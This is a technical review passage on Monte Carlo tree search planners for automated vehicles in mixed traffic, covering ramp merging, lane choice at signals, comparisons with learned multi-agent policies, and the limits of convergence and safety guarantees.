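The gap at 16 seconds is 16 metres too short, but the vehicle behind it is a CAV, which can open the gap by driving on average 1 m/s slower than the HDV ahead. Suppose the HDV travels at 22 m/s and the CAV is at 21 m/s when the merge happens. The gap at 20 seconds is long enough but lies between two HDVs travelling at 24 m/s. If the latest merging time is 22 seconds, the earlier gap scores 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 and the later gap scores 0.8 − 9.6 = −8.8. The search therefore selects the earlier gap and has the CAV behind it slow down. The published formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, so a search for the highest score would select the later gap, which would score 10.4 against 3.9 for the earlier one.

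The lower layer then computes the ramp CAV's trajectory. With equal weights on acceleration and jerk, acceleration peaks at 1.7 m/s² after about 2 seconds. The car reaches 28.4 m/s halfway and slows symmetrically to 20 m/s as it arrives beside the gap.

A merge from the simulations follows a similar pattern. The ramp vehicle accelerates from 10 to 30 m/s within 10 seconds, later slows to 21 m/s with a maximum deceleration of about 0.7 m/s², and merges. The vehicle behind the gap slows from 27 to 22 m/s to make room. The vehicle ahead of the gap also slows, from 27 to 24 m/s, although this shrinks the gap and none of the four actions involves a leader braking. The speed term in the score may explain this, because it pulls all three vehicles towards 20 m/s. Each such merge therefore slows traffic in the main lane somewhat.

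### Delay and stability in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 180-second SUMO runs. Demand was 1,400, 1,800 or 2,200 vehicles per hour, with 50%, 65% or 80% of the traffic in the main lane and penetration rates from 20% to 80%. The simulated human drivers follow the IDM and SUMO's lane-change model with some random variation, but the planner predicts that HDVs in the main lane will hold their speed. Its predictions are therefore sometimes wrong, which makes the test harder than if the planner used the same driving model as the simulation.

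One baseline has no merging control. The other is a PID controller, a standard feedback method that adjusts each vehicle's speed in response to present, accumulated and changing errors. It reacts to conflicts but does not plan ahead. At a penetration rate of 20% and the highest demand, the total travel times were:

| Share in main lane / on ramp | No control | PID | MCTS-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
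| 50% / 50% | 206.8 min | 203.7 min | 181.5 min |
| 65% / 35% | 165.1 min | 149.6 min | 140.9 min |
| 80% / 20% | 127.0 min | 114.8 min | 107.1 min |

MCTS-H saves 12% to 16% compared with no control and 6% to 11% compared with PID. Comparisons between demand levels are less reliable. In the 80/20 case without control, the average speed is the same at 1,400 and 2,200 vehicles per hour, so 57% more vehicles should increase total travel time by about 57%. The published total rises by only 16%, which suggests that fewer vehicles entered the road than the demand figure implies.

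The advantage over PID shrinks as more vehicles become CAVs. These are the gains in average speed with an even split and the highest demand (which the paper gives as 2,200 vehicles per hour in its tables and 2,400 in its discussion of penetration rates):

| Penetration rate | Gain over no control | Gain over PID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16.9% | 20.1% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 22.5% | 4.0% |

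One plausible reason is that choosing the right gap matters most when CAVs can open only a few gaps. When most vehicles can respond, simple feedback does nearly as well.

The headline result is for a penetration rate of 60%, at which MCTS-H cut the average delay by 68.92% compared with no control and by 24.67% compared with PID. The delay under MCTS-H was below 7 seconds per vehicle in every test, so the reduction compared with PID was at most 2.3 seconds per vehicle. At 1,800 vehicles per hour, the delay rose from 2.44 seconds at a penetration rate of 20% to 3.38 at 40%, then fell to 1.99 at 60%. Wang and colleagues suggest that interactions between CAVs and HDVs create more uncertainty at middle penetration rates. Lin found a similar peak in safety violations, but chance could also explain a difference of about one second in delay, because a run at this demand has only about 90 vehicles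 and the paper reports neither repeated runs nor any measure of variation.

The evidence on stability comes from diagrams of vehicle positions over time. Under MCTS-H, the lines stay smooth and no wave of braking travels backwards through the traffic. Under PID, a band of slower driving lasts from about 45 to 140 seconds, though it never becomes a serious jam. The abstract reports that MCTS-H eliminates extreme accelerations, but the paper gives no count of them and no figures for collisions or near misses.

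Wang and colleagues report no computing times, but speed is unlikely to be a problem for a single ramp vehicle. Twenty action nodes with three vehicles each would require solving 60 sets of six equations, which an ordinary processor can easily do in the one second between decisions. More importantly, they don't test a baseline that uses the same trajectory solver but picks the gap by a simple rule, such as taking the first one that passes the check. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the search and how much from the smooth trajectories.

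### Lane changes before a traffic light

At a traffic light, the signal determines which vehicles may go, and the remaining discrete choice for a CAV is which lane to use. *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Isolated Signalized Intersections* uses tree search to make this choice. Its planner can receive data from the human-driven vehicles, which are also connected, but cannot control them. It plans the path of one CAV at a time.

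Each path through the tree is a lane-changing strategy, which specifies when the car changes lanes and in which direction. If a car can stay, move left or move right at each of 20 time steps, there are up to 3.5 billion strategies. For a given strategy, the lower layer computes the acceleration profile with mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization that combines linear formulas with yes-or-no decisions. This takes more computation than solving six equations, and *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Isolated Signalized Intersections* uses a parallel version of MCTS to explore the strategies.

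Some strategies have no workable acceleration profile. Suppose the search schedules a lane change 2 seconds from now, and another car is level with the CAV in the next lane. To get 10 metres ahead or behind by then, the CAV would have to accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². The lower layer can detect that this is too much, but only the search can postpone the lane change, by trying another branch.

### Planning every step on a one-lane road

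Cheng and colleagues' 2020 planner, MCTS-MTF, has no separate trajectory optimizer. They argue that dividing a trajectory into segments of constant speed or constant acceleration is unrealistic, and they let the search choose the CAV's movement with as few restrictions as possible.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a closely related search in *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow Safety Via Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*. They divide the traffic on a one-lane road into units, each with a CAV in front and HDVs behind it. Since vehicles cannot overtake, the CAV sets the pace for its unit. At each time step, the search chooses the CAV's next action, and a car-following formula with a reaction time and a random term moves the HDVs. Rollouts continue with random actions until all the vehicles have passed the traffic light or one crashes, reverses, speeds or runs a red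 light.

This gives a far larger tree than the one for ramp merging. A car at the free-flow speed of 8.33 m/s takes 48 seconds to cover the 400-metre test road. Even with a choice of only three actions each second, that allows about 8 × 10²² sequences. The planner therefore skips the search when the CAV's action would hardly affect the cars behind. In the formula for this test, a one-metre change in spacing alters the next driver's speed by about 1.4 m/s at a spacing of 25 metres, but by only 0.014 m/s at 60 metres.

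In a case study, MCTS-MTF cut travel time by 3.5% and fuel use by 6.5%. It also ran eight times as fast as plain MCTS, which Cheng and colleagues consider promising for real-time use. The small time saving makes sense when the signal is fixed. In the follow-up's test, the light is green for 30 seconds, yellow for 5 and red for 35. A car that sets off when the light turns green and drives at 8.33 m/s arrives after 48 seconds and waits 22 seconds at the red light. At 5.7 m/s, it would arrive just as the light turned green again. It would cross hardly any earlier, but neither it nor the cars behind it would have to stop.

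Smoother driving also reduced the speed differences between vehicles. The follow-up's crash potential index is the sum of these differences wherever a car is faster than the one ahead. With six vehicles, the index was 162.6 when the CAV drove like a human, 43.4 with MCTS-MTF and 38.1 with the search that minimizes the index directly. Most of the improvement was thus a by-product of saving time and fuel. However, the index does not account for distance, so a car closing in from 100 metres counts as much as one closing in at the same speed from 5 metres.

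### What the trajectory layer cannot repair

An optimized trajectory is physically feasible only if the lower layer enforces the vehicle's limits. The six equations in MCTS-H fix the start and end of a trajectory but do not limit its speed or acceleration. Wang and colleagues use a grid of time points to keep the trajectory within the speed and acceleration limits, but they do not explain what the planner does if a trajectory exceeds them.

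The quick check does not close this gap, because it ignores the required merging speed. Suppose a car at 20 m/s has to travel 20 metres farther in the next 4 seconds than it would at constant speed, and merge at 20 m/s. The check calculates an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a final speed of 30 m/s, and accepts the plan. But the car also has to slow back down to 20 m/s, and with limits of 3.5 m/s² for accelerating and 4 m/s² for braking, it can gain at most 15 metres.

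The check can also reject a gap that the car could reach. This error is harder to notice because the search cuts the branch before the solver runs on it. If a gap in the earlier example reached the merge point after 14.5 seconds, the check would reject it, because constant acceleration would bring the car to 35 m/s. The solver could find a trajectory to the same gap with a top speed of 32.8 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 2.9 m/s², provided the jerk limit is at least 4.2 m/s³ (the paper gives no value for this limit).

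The chosen gap can also become too small if a human driver doesn't behave as predicted. Suppose the search picks a gap in which the HDV behind should be 30 metres away at the merge, but its driver accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for the last 10 seconds. The HDV is then 25 metres farther forward than predicted, which leaves only 5 metres, even though the trajectory to the original merging point is still smooth. Replanning every second helps only while the merging car can still reach another gap.

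The plans for two ramp vehicles can conflict when the CAV behind one gap is also the CAV ahead of the next, because one plan may tell it to slow down while the other tells it to accelerate. With 1,100 ramp vehicles per hour and 16 seconds from the start of control to the merge, about five ramp vehicles are between these points at once. Wang and colleagues treat each merge as a separate local problem and do not describe how the coordinator would resolve such a conflict. They recommend the method for single-lane roads with one ramp, and list more realistic human behaviour, communication delays and sensor errors as future work.

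## Tree search compared with learned driving policies

After training, a learned driving policy needs only milliseconds to choose an action. In the 2024 tests on the three-lane road, the MARL baseline crashed so often that it was a poor comparison for the search. The same group at Tongji University in Shanghai has since trained a much better policy, TPE-MARL, which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*. In their 2026 revision, they compare it with a central tree search on 1,000 traffic scenarios, using the search as the reference standard and calling it an "exact" oracle.

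### How the policy learns

Each CAV has nine possible actions. A neural network scores them using the CAV's own state and the states of up to six nearby vehicles, and the CAV takes the action with the highest score. During training, a second network with access to the full traffic state combines the scores of all the CAVs into one value for the group. This design, called QMIX, ensures that a higher score for one vehicle never lowers the group's value. If each vehicle picks its own highest-scoring action, together they therefore take the joint action that the networks rate highest. The vehicles don't need the second network after training.

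The drawback is that a vehicle's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what another vehicle chooses at the same moment. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow gap, moving over is the best action if the other car also moves over, and the worst of the three if it brakes. QMIX cannot represent both rankings for the same traffic state.

Random trial and error rarely finds manoeuvres that need several vehicles at once, so training adds two rewards to the ordinary one:

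r = r_traffic + β₁ / √visits + β₂ · r_collab

Here "visits" is the number of times the vehicles have been in a similar arrangement. To identify similar arrangements, the method reduces the difference between two CAVs' observations to its size and a nine-bit code for its direction, which allows 512 directions. Before weighting, the reward is 1 for a new arrangement and 0.1 for one that occurs for the hundredth time. The collaboration reward r_collab is high when information about one vehicle helps predict another's surroundings one step later.

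The best weights for the two extra rewards were 0.01 for β₁ and 0.02 for β₂. With β₂ at 0.2, the cars learned to drive at almost zero speed, because traffic that hardly moves is easy to predict. With the best weights, the policy completed an average of 98.43% of its tasks across 12 combinations of traffic density and penetration rate, compared with 84.42% for a version without the extra rewards.

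### Results at five penetration rates

The search knows the state of every vehicle and plans for all the CAVs together, while the policy runs separately on each CAV.

| CAVs | Method | Speed | Tasks completed | Collisions per 1,000 | TTC | Time between lane changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Search | 15.24 m/s | 99.81% | 0.18 | 7.62 s | 19.2 s |
| 25% | Policy | 16.70 m/s | 99.30% | 1.03 | 5.03 s | 7.1 s |
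| 40% | Search | 16.33 m/s | 99.69% | 0.25 | 7.91 s | 18.0 s |
| 40% | Policy | 16.76 m/s | 99.06% | 1.07 | 6.85 s | 8.5 s |
| 50% | Search | 17.03 m/s | 99.78% | 0.29 | 9.08 s | 18.1 s |
| 50% | Policy | 17.06 m/s | 98.92% | 1.11 | 8.55 s | 9.8 s |
| 67% | Search | 17.16 m/s | 99.66% | 0.37 | 9.21 s | 16.8 s |
| 67% | Policy | 17.47 m/s | 99.09% | 1.63 | 7.43 s | 8.9 s |
| 100% | Search | 18.13 m/s | 99.56% | 0.14 | 11.27 s | 18.1 s |
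| 100% | Policy | 18.80 m/s | 97.78% | 0.30 | 8.93 s | 8.9 s |

The paper's table headings give collisions per thousand, but its text treats such figures as percentages. Per thousand is almost certainly right. A vehicle that crashes presumably does not complete its task, so a method's completion and collision rates should not add up to more than 100%. If the collision figures were percentages, the rates at 67% CAVs would add up to 100.72% for the policy and 109.33% for CDS, another learned method in the paper.

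The collision rates are probably per vehicle rather than per scenario, since a rate over 1,000 scenarios would be a whole number per thousand. If so, at a penetration rate of 25%, about one vehicle in 5,600 crashed with tree search and one in 970 with the learned policy. A test of 20,000 vehicles, for example, would have had about 4 crashes with the search and 21 with the policy.

At every penetration rate, the policy drove faster than the search but had more collisions and a shorter TTC. Greater speed doesn't fully explain the extra collisions, because at 50% CAVs the policy was only 0.2% faster and still had nearly four times as many.

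Han and colleagues emphasize that the policy's completion rate is always within 1.8% of the search's. But when all vehicles were CAVs, the policy failed to complete about five times as many tasks as the search (2.22% versus 0.44%). Few of these failures can have been crashes, since the collision rate was 0.03%. Most were probably vehicles that did not reach their target lane in time.

### Why the search is not exact

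An exact solver returns the best plan for its model and can prove that no better one exists. MCTS only estimates values from sampled futures and ignores anything beyond its planning horizon. The paper describes the search's computation as unbounded, but later attributes the planner's cautious driving to its "finite planning horizon".

The tree search may also have had too few rollouts. If it used 1,200, as the group's other benchmark search did, it would have left at least 82% of the joint actions for four CAVs untried at the first step.

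Higher speed alone does not prove that the policy found better plans, because the reward also covers safety and completed tasks. Total reward would be a better measure. If both methods use the same reward, an optimal search with full information cannot have a lower expected reward than a policy with less information, so a reliably higher score for the policy would mean that the search is not optimal. The comparison table does not report total reward, so it cannot show whether the policy found better plans.

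The search's short horizon may explain its lower speed. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a learned policy still gives 37% weight to a reward ten seconds away, while a search that looks two seconds ahead leaves it out. In one of the paper's examples, a CAV under the learned policy stays in the left lane for nearly 30 seconds to pass two slower human drivers before it moves right. A short search would count little of the reward for beginning such a manoeuvre.

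Han and colleagues argue that the limited horizon makes the search conservative around unpredictable human drivers. This fits the large speed difference at 25% CAVs, but the learned policy was still 3.7% faster at 100% CAVs, where there are no human drivers. That result could be explained by the search running too few rollouts to cover the joint action space, which is largest at 100% CAVs.

The search remains a strong reference planner, particularly on safety. But "near-optimal" in this paper means close to the performance of one particular search, which has weaknesses. The search also has more information, central control and more computing time than the learned policy, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Running the search on each vehicle, with the policy's observations and a computing limit of 0.1 seconds, would show how much of its safety advantage remains.

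### How often the two agree

Han and colleagues also checked whether the policy chooses the same actions as the search. In one representative episode of 100 steps, single-vehicle actions matched 69.49% of the time, compared with 33.94% for the version without the extra rewards. The complete joint action matched in 15.73% of steps, which they report is about 1,050 times the rate for random choices by four vehicles.

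Random choice is a very weak baseline, however. If each vehicle independently matched the search 69.49% of the time, four vehicles would all match in 23% of steps, and five would all match in 16%. The joint result is therefore about what would be expected from the single-vehicle result, and adds no separate evidence of coordination.

A mismatch may be harmless if the two actions are about equally good. When the joint actions differed, the search rated the policy's choice 0.23 lower on average, which the paper calls negligible. But this average could include a rare, serious mistake, since 99 mismatches with no gap and one with a gap of 23 would also average 0.23. The ratings are also less reliable for actions that the search has rarely tried, which may include some of the policy's choices.

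A broader measure scores how closely steering and speed decisions agree with the search's ratings across all the test scenarios. Each is scored separately, and 1 means full agreement. TPE-MARL averaged 0.97 for steering and 0.99 for speed. The best alternatives each did well on only one of the two. SI2E scored 0.93 for steering and 0.84 for speed, while SPIE scored 0.84 for steering and 0.95 for speed. These results are better evidence than the single episode that the policy has learned to favor many of the decisions the search rates highly.

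### Driving with small robots

The group also tested TPE-MARL on robot cars 45 cm long, with a top speed of 1 m/s. Two CAVs had to make a zipper merge, with another robot standing in for the human-driven vehicle. Over ten trials, the task took 9.16 seconds on average with TPE-MARL, compared with 10.51 seconds with separately trained policies and 11.24 seconds with a rule-based method. The first CAV slowed down early to make room for the second, despite sensor delays of up to 33 milliseconds and imperfect steering.

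In the robot trials, the learned policy took 18.5 milliseconds to make one decision, and the whole process from sensing to movement took 45.2 milliseconds. These results support only the learned policy. The tree search did not run on the robots, so the trials did not test its speed or its tolerance of sensor errors.

### The reference solution from Munich

A group at the Technical University of Munich had the idea of a reference search several years earlier. Its central MCTS planned for all the vehicles in a highway scene, and the group offered it as a comparison for faster planners, accepting that it might not work in real traffic. Knies and Diermeyer (2020), in *Data-Driven Test Scenario Generation for Cooperative Maneuver Planning on Highways*, then replaced it, because MCTS cannot guarantee an optimal solution. They chose an older method called A*, which always continues from the node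 with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The cost so far is g(n), and h(n) estimates the remaining cost. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan that A* selects is optimal, because every alternative costs at least as much.

For h, Knies and Diermeyer use the unavoidable cost of reaching the vehicle's desired speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 25 m/s needs 3.6 seconds to reach it at an acceleration of 1.4 m/s². Its relative speed deficit falls steadily from 20% to zero in that time, which gives a cost of ½ · 0.2 · 3.6 = 0.36 that other traffic can only increase.

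The guarantee covers only the available actions and time steps. Each vehicle has seven actions, so with four vehicles every step multiplies the number of possible states by 2,401. Knies and Diermeyer therefore consider at most four vehicles. When a scenario still exceeds the time or memory limit, the planner fixes the early part of its best plan and continues from there, and the guarantee no longer applies.

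They also include a weak baseline, which the TPE-MARL comparison table lacks. A simple driver model that reacts to traffic without planning ahead sets the expected upper end of the cost range, and A* sets the lower end. On 2,255 scenarios from recorded German motorway traffic, their average costs were 1.20 and 0.55 respectively. A new planner with an average cost of 0.75 would achieve 69% of A*'s improvement over the driver model. A completion rate of 98% is harder to interpret without such a baseline, because a simple driver model might achieve nearly the same rate.

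The choice of scenarios can also affect the comparison. Knies and Diermeyer keep only scenarios in which one vehicle accepts a disadvantage and the total cost falls by at least as much. In one of them, a car speeds up so that a faster vehicle behind it can change lanes without braking, which reduces the total cost from 7.6 to 0.9. On roads without a merge, the main cooperative action was a lane change to the right in 85.8% of the scenarios and braking to open a gap, as in the boxed-in scene, in only 4.7%. An average over ordinary traffic could therefore hide large differences in how well planners handle the cases that need this kind of help.

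### Networks that guide the search

A learned network can also guide a tree search by suggesting which actions to try, or by estimating the value of a state so that the search does not need a long rollout. In 2020, Kurzer and colleagues used a network to suggest actions for several vehicles. Performance improved greatly when the search ran few iterations, but it fell seriously in one merging scenario. Two later studies report clearer figures, but each search in them controls a single vehicle.

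Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, simulated a road 10.2 metres wide without lane markings. All the vehicles are automated, and there are no human drivers. Each vehicle plans only for itself, with 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration, and assumes that its neighbours will keep their present speed and direction. The network adds a third term to the UCT rule:

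k · P(a) / ( n(a) + 1 )

Here k is a constant, and P(a) is the probability that the network gives to action a. With k = 1 and P(a) = 0.6, this term adds 0.6 before the first visit but only 0.1 after five visits, so the network influences the early choices and the search's own results soon outweigh it.

These are the average numbers of collisions in one simulated hour, over five runs:

| Iterations | 5,400 vehicles/h, unguided | 5,400 vehicles/h, guided | 12,000 vehicles/h, unguided | 12,000 vehicles/h, guided |
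| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 90.0 | 113.8 | 384.8 | 400.8 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 0 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the lighter traffic, the guided search had no collisions with 100 iterations, while the unguided search needed 500. With only 30 or 50 iterations, guidance made the results slightly worse. Peridis and colleagues attribute this to the network's training data, which came from searches with 1,000 iterations. A search that stops early has little chance to correct misleading guidance from the network.

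When the network drove alone, there were 22 collisions per hour in the lightest traffic, 35 at 9,400 vehicles per hour and 61 in the heaviest. Yet the network had chosen the same action as the search in 72% of cases, slightly more than TPE-MARL's 69.49%. A policy with a match rate of around 70% can therefore drive much worse than the search. It could also drive well, because random rollouts can lead the search itself to choose different actions in identical situations. Running the search twice on the same scenes would show how high a match rate is achievable.

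The network also took 44 milliseconds to make its predictions for the first three levels of the tree. If these predictions save 400 iterations, they speed up the decision only if an iteration takes more than 0.11 milliseconds, and in a fast search it may well take less. Peridis and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to combining two programming languages, so with a better implementation the predictions could save time overall.

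Information about vehicles approaching from behind made a larger difference than the network did. At 9,400 vehicles per hour and 1,000 iterations, cars that considered only the vehicles ahead had 25.8 collisions, while cars that also considered those behind had none. The reward penalizes risky distances in both directions, so a car tends to protect its own safety by making room for faster cars behind it, without a joint plan or a cooperation factor.

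Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BIDA*, give networks a larger role. Their planner controls one car among simulated human drivers and, in one of the two test scenes, pedestrians. A policy network's probabilities multiply the exploration bonus, much as the action preference does in the 2024 search. A value network replaces the rollout, so a new node's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of everything that follows:

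Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′)

The tests cover a five-lane highway and a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights, with 200 episodes per method in each scene. An "invasive action" is one that makes another driver brake harder than 2 m/s².

| Method | Collisions, highway | Collisions, T-junction | Invasive actions, both scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIDA | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Plain tree search | 28 | 41 | 26 |
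| Learned policy alone | 61 | 61 | 41 |
| Rule-based driving | 30 | 76 | 42 |

Search and learning clearly worked better together than separately, but collisions still occurred in 3% to 4% of episodes, which is far too many for a real car. The paper reports speed improvements over the learned policy of 17.74% on the highway and 14.15% at the junction, but the times in its table differ by only about 2% and 3%. Yu and colleagues also say that BIDA reduces computation, but they give no computing times.

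Like the lane-free planner, BIDA assumes that surrounding vehicles will keep their speed, so its search cannot plan for another driver to open a gap. Neither study therefore gives direct evidence about coordinating a group of vehicles.

For several CAVs, the search could use a separate probability distribution for each vehicle and multiply the probabilities. But this has the same weakness as separate value estimates. If the network assigns a high probability to braking for each car at the narrow gap, the search will explore the option in which both move over less. A network that rates complete joint actions could avoid this problem, but it would need training examples in which both cars moved over.

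## What the search can and cannot guarantee

Test results show how a planner drove in the situations its designers simulated, while a guarantee covers every situation that meets its conditions. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on how realistic those conditions are.

### Convergence with unlimited rollouts

The best-known guarantee for MCTS dates from 2006, when Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. Their theorem covers problems with a finite horizon, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. The probability that UCT picks a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of rollouts grows without limit. The theorem also requires a correct model, which in traffic means that simulated drivers react with the same probabilities as real ones.

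None of this sets a useful limit at 200 rollouts. The bound on the probability of a wrong choice is

C · (1/n)^x, with x = (ρ/2) · (Δ/36)²

where Δ is the difference in value between the two best actions, and C and ρ are constants of unspecified size. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, then x is about 0.0000039. Halving the bound would multiply the number of rollouts by 2 to the power of 259,200.

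UCT does far better than this in practice. In random two-player game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of rollouts it needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves at each step and D is the depth. For two CAVs with 81 joint actions and a manoeuvre of 17 steps, as in the boxed-in scene, the same growth would mean about 10¹⁶ rollouts. This comparison is crude because a car usually has many almost equally good plans. But even without a tree, 200 rollouts are few. If an action gets 50 of them and the results are independent, its average has a 95% margin of error of up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

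The 2006 proof also has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that it treats certain results inside the tree as independent, although each choice depends on what earlier rollouts found further down. They repair the proof by replacing the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a power of the visit count, which makes the search explore more. The average error in the root's value is then at most

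γᴴ · ε₀ + O(1/√n)

Here H is the depth of the tree in steps, and ε₀ is the largest error in the values that the search assigns at the bottom of the tree. More rollouts shrink only the second term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a depth of 20 steps, or two seconds, γᴴ is 0.82, so the bound never falls below 82% of ε₀, however many rollouts the search runs. The repaired theorem also assumes that a joint action always leads to the same next state, which is untrue on a road with human drivers. Shah and colleagues leave random transitions to future work.

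Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the 1/√n rate dispiriting, since halving that part of the error takes four times as many rollouts. Chang proves a faster rate, ln(n)/n, for a method that treats each complete policy as a single option. This is of little use for driving because the method has to try the options before it can compare them. One car with nine actions has about 10¹⁹ fixed plans for 20 steps, not counting plans that react to other drivers.

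*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) shows how slow UCT can be, using an artificial problem in which the search can stop or continue at each of 16 steps. Stopping at once earns 15/16, and each further step lowers the reward for stopping by 1/16, but continuing to the very end earns 1. UCT needs at least e^(e^25) rollouts, a number with about 31 billion digits, to first reach the end, even though a complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 paths.

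Braking to help a neighbour is a similar but milder case. Each step loses speed and the benefit comes only at the end, but a CAV that misses one braking step may still open the gap. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) also notes that worst-case results do not explain UCT's success in Go with a limited number of rollouts. Even so, those worst-case results mean that good performance in ordinary traffic does not prove the search will find an unusual manoeuvre.

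### Choosing at the same moment

Keeping separate value estimates for each vehicle, as Decoupled-UCT does, adds another problem. Consider two CAVs at a junction that share a score, as they do with λ = 1. The score is 10 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait and −20 if both go. If each car's UCT rule tries "go" first and then "wait", both cars record −20 for going and 0 for waiting. Because their statistics are identical, they keep making the same choice, and the search never samples the case where only one car goes. It ends with both waiting, which is not a Nash equilibrium because either car could raise the score to 10 by changing only its own action.

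The random choices that Kurzer and colleagues add to their macro-action planner help the cars settle on an order, but not reliably. Suppose both cars plan to wait, but each goes soon in 5% of the rollouts. Going soon then averages 8.5 and waiting 0.5, so both cars may switch to going together, which scores −20 again. They settle on an order only if chance makes the two cars' averages differ enough.

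In *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer found this kind of cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. At the game's only equilibrium, a player chooses rock 6.25% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 31.25%. UCT instead settled into a cycle in which both players used each option a third of the time. An opponent who knew this could raise their average payoff from 50 to 58 by always playing rock. When the two players had different exploration constants, the first chose scissors 81% of the time, and an opponent who always played rock would earn about 87.

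Other selection rules have better guarantees. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium for rules that are nearly Hannan consistent, meaning that in the long run they do almost as well as the best fixed action would have. But *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) constructs a rule with this property that leads the standard search far from equilibrium. Kovařík and Lisý restore convergence by updating each player's estimates with the average result of the joint action so far, instead of the latest result. In their experiments, the standard search converged with two common rules, and did so faster than the modified search.

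These positive results all assume two players with opposite interests, so none covers cooperating cars. Reaching an equilibrium also would not guarantee the best joint outcome. In the earlier example of a narrow gap between parked vehicles, one car holding its line while the other brakes is an equilibrium with a score of 5, although 10 is possible. A central search over joint actions avoids this problem among CAVs because it chooses all their actions together.

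### A collision penalty is a price

Most of these planners discourage crashes by subtracting a penalty from the score. UCT maximizes the average score, so it can trade safety for speed. With a penalty of 50, a 2% risk of a crash lowers the average by 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, and the planner will accept that risk for any gain larger than 1 point. A vehicle that took a 2% risk at each of 50 merges would have a 64% chance of at least one crash.

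Discounting makes a later crash count even less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a penalty of 50 five seconds from now counts as about 30, so a gain of 1 point now justifies a crash risk of up to 3.3%. A larger penalty lowers this limit, as in the example from the three-lane road, but some gain will always outweigh a small enough risk.

With a constraint, the planner maximizes the reward only among plans whose probability of a collision is below a chosen limit, such as one in a million. It cannot exceed this limit to gain speed. Enforcing the constraint requires estimating the probability of a collision, and a few hundred rollouts are too few to measure a probability that small.

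### Rare events in the search and in tests

If a driver does something dangerous once in a thousand rollouts, the probability that 200 independent rollouts all miss it is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 82% of searches will treat the action as free of this danger, even if they spend their whole budget on it. With 50 rollouts for the action, 95% will miss the danger. A search needs about 3,000 rollouts for that action to have a 95% chance of including the event.

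A search that does encounter the event overestimates its probability. One collision in 200 rollouts gives an estimated risk of 0.5%, five times the true value. The vehicle may therefore begin a manoeuvre after one search and abandon it after the next, although the traffic has not changed. Designers can reduce the problem by simulating dangerous reactions more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. This works only if they know which reactions are dangerous and the driver model can produce them.

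The same arithmetic applies to test results. If the true collision rate is p, the probability of no collisions in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

| Independent runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

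Lin's level-k planner had no collisions in the 40 runs of each test, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 7.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a collision. These limits apply only to the simulated traffic, so if every simulated driver follows the same formula, even three million runs would provide no information about drivers who don't.

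### When the model is wrong

Errors in the driver model do not average out over many rollouts, because every rollout contains them. In the roundabout tests in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, the planner did best when it treated its driver model as certain, since the simulated drivers followed that same model. Bouton and colleagues' merging planner likewise avoided collisions only when it had each driver's true cooperation level.

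Stegmaier and colleagues found that sensor errors also reduce performance, and that planning from many possible starting positions restored most of the loss. Their remedy assumes that the errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed. Random errors of half a metre partly cancel out across many starting positions. But a badly calibrated sensor that places every car half a metre too far away shifts all the starting positions in the same direction, so the planner plans gaps half a metre too short.

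Lost messages are a further risk for planners that depend on radio. Han and colleagues assume perfect communication, as do Xu and colleagues in their 2019 intersection planner. If each instruction has an independent 5% chance of getting lost, both CAVs in the boxed-in scene receive theirs about 90% of the time, and only one does 9.5% of the time. If the helper never gets the instruction to brake, the other CAV may steer towards a gap that has not opened. With eight CAVs, all the instructions arrive only 66% of the time. Resending them every 0.1 seconds helps with isolated losses but not with an outage that lasts a second or more.

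Late messages are harder to notice. If a human driver brakes at 8 m/s² and the coordinator's data are half a second old, the coordinator will overestimate that driver's speed by 4 m/s in every rollout. A CAV can limit the harm by checking with its own sensors that a gap exists before it moves, and by having a safe manoeuvre ready that needs no radio.

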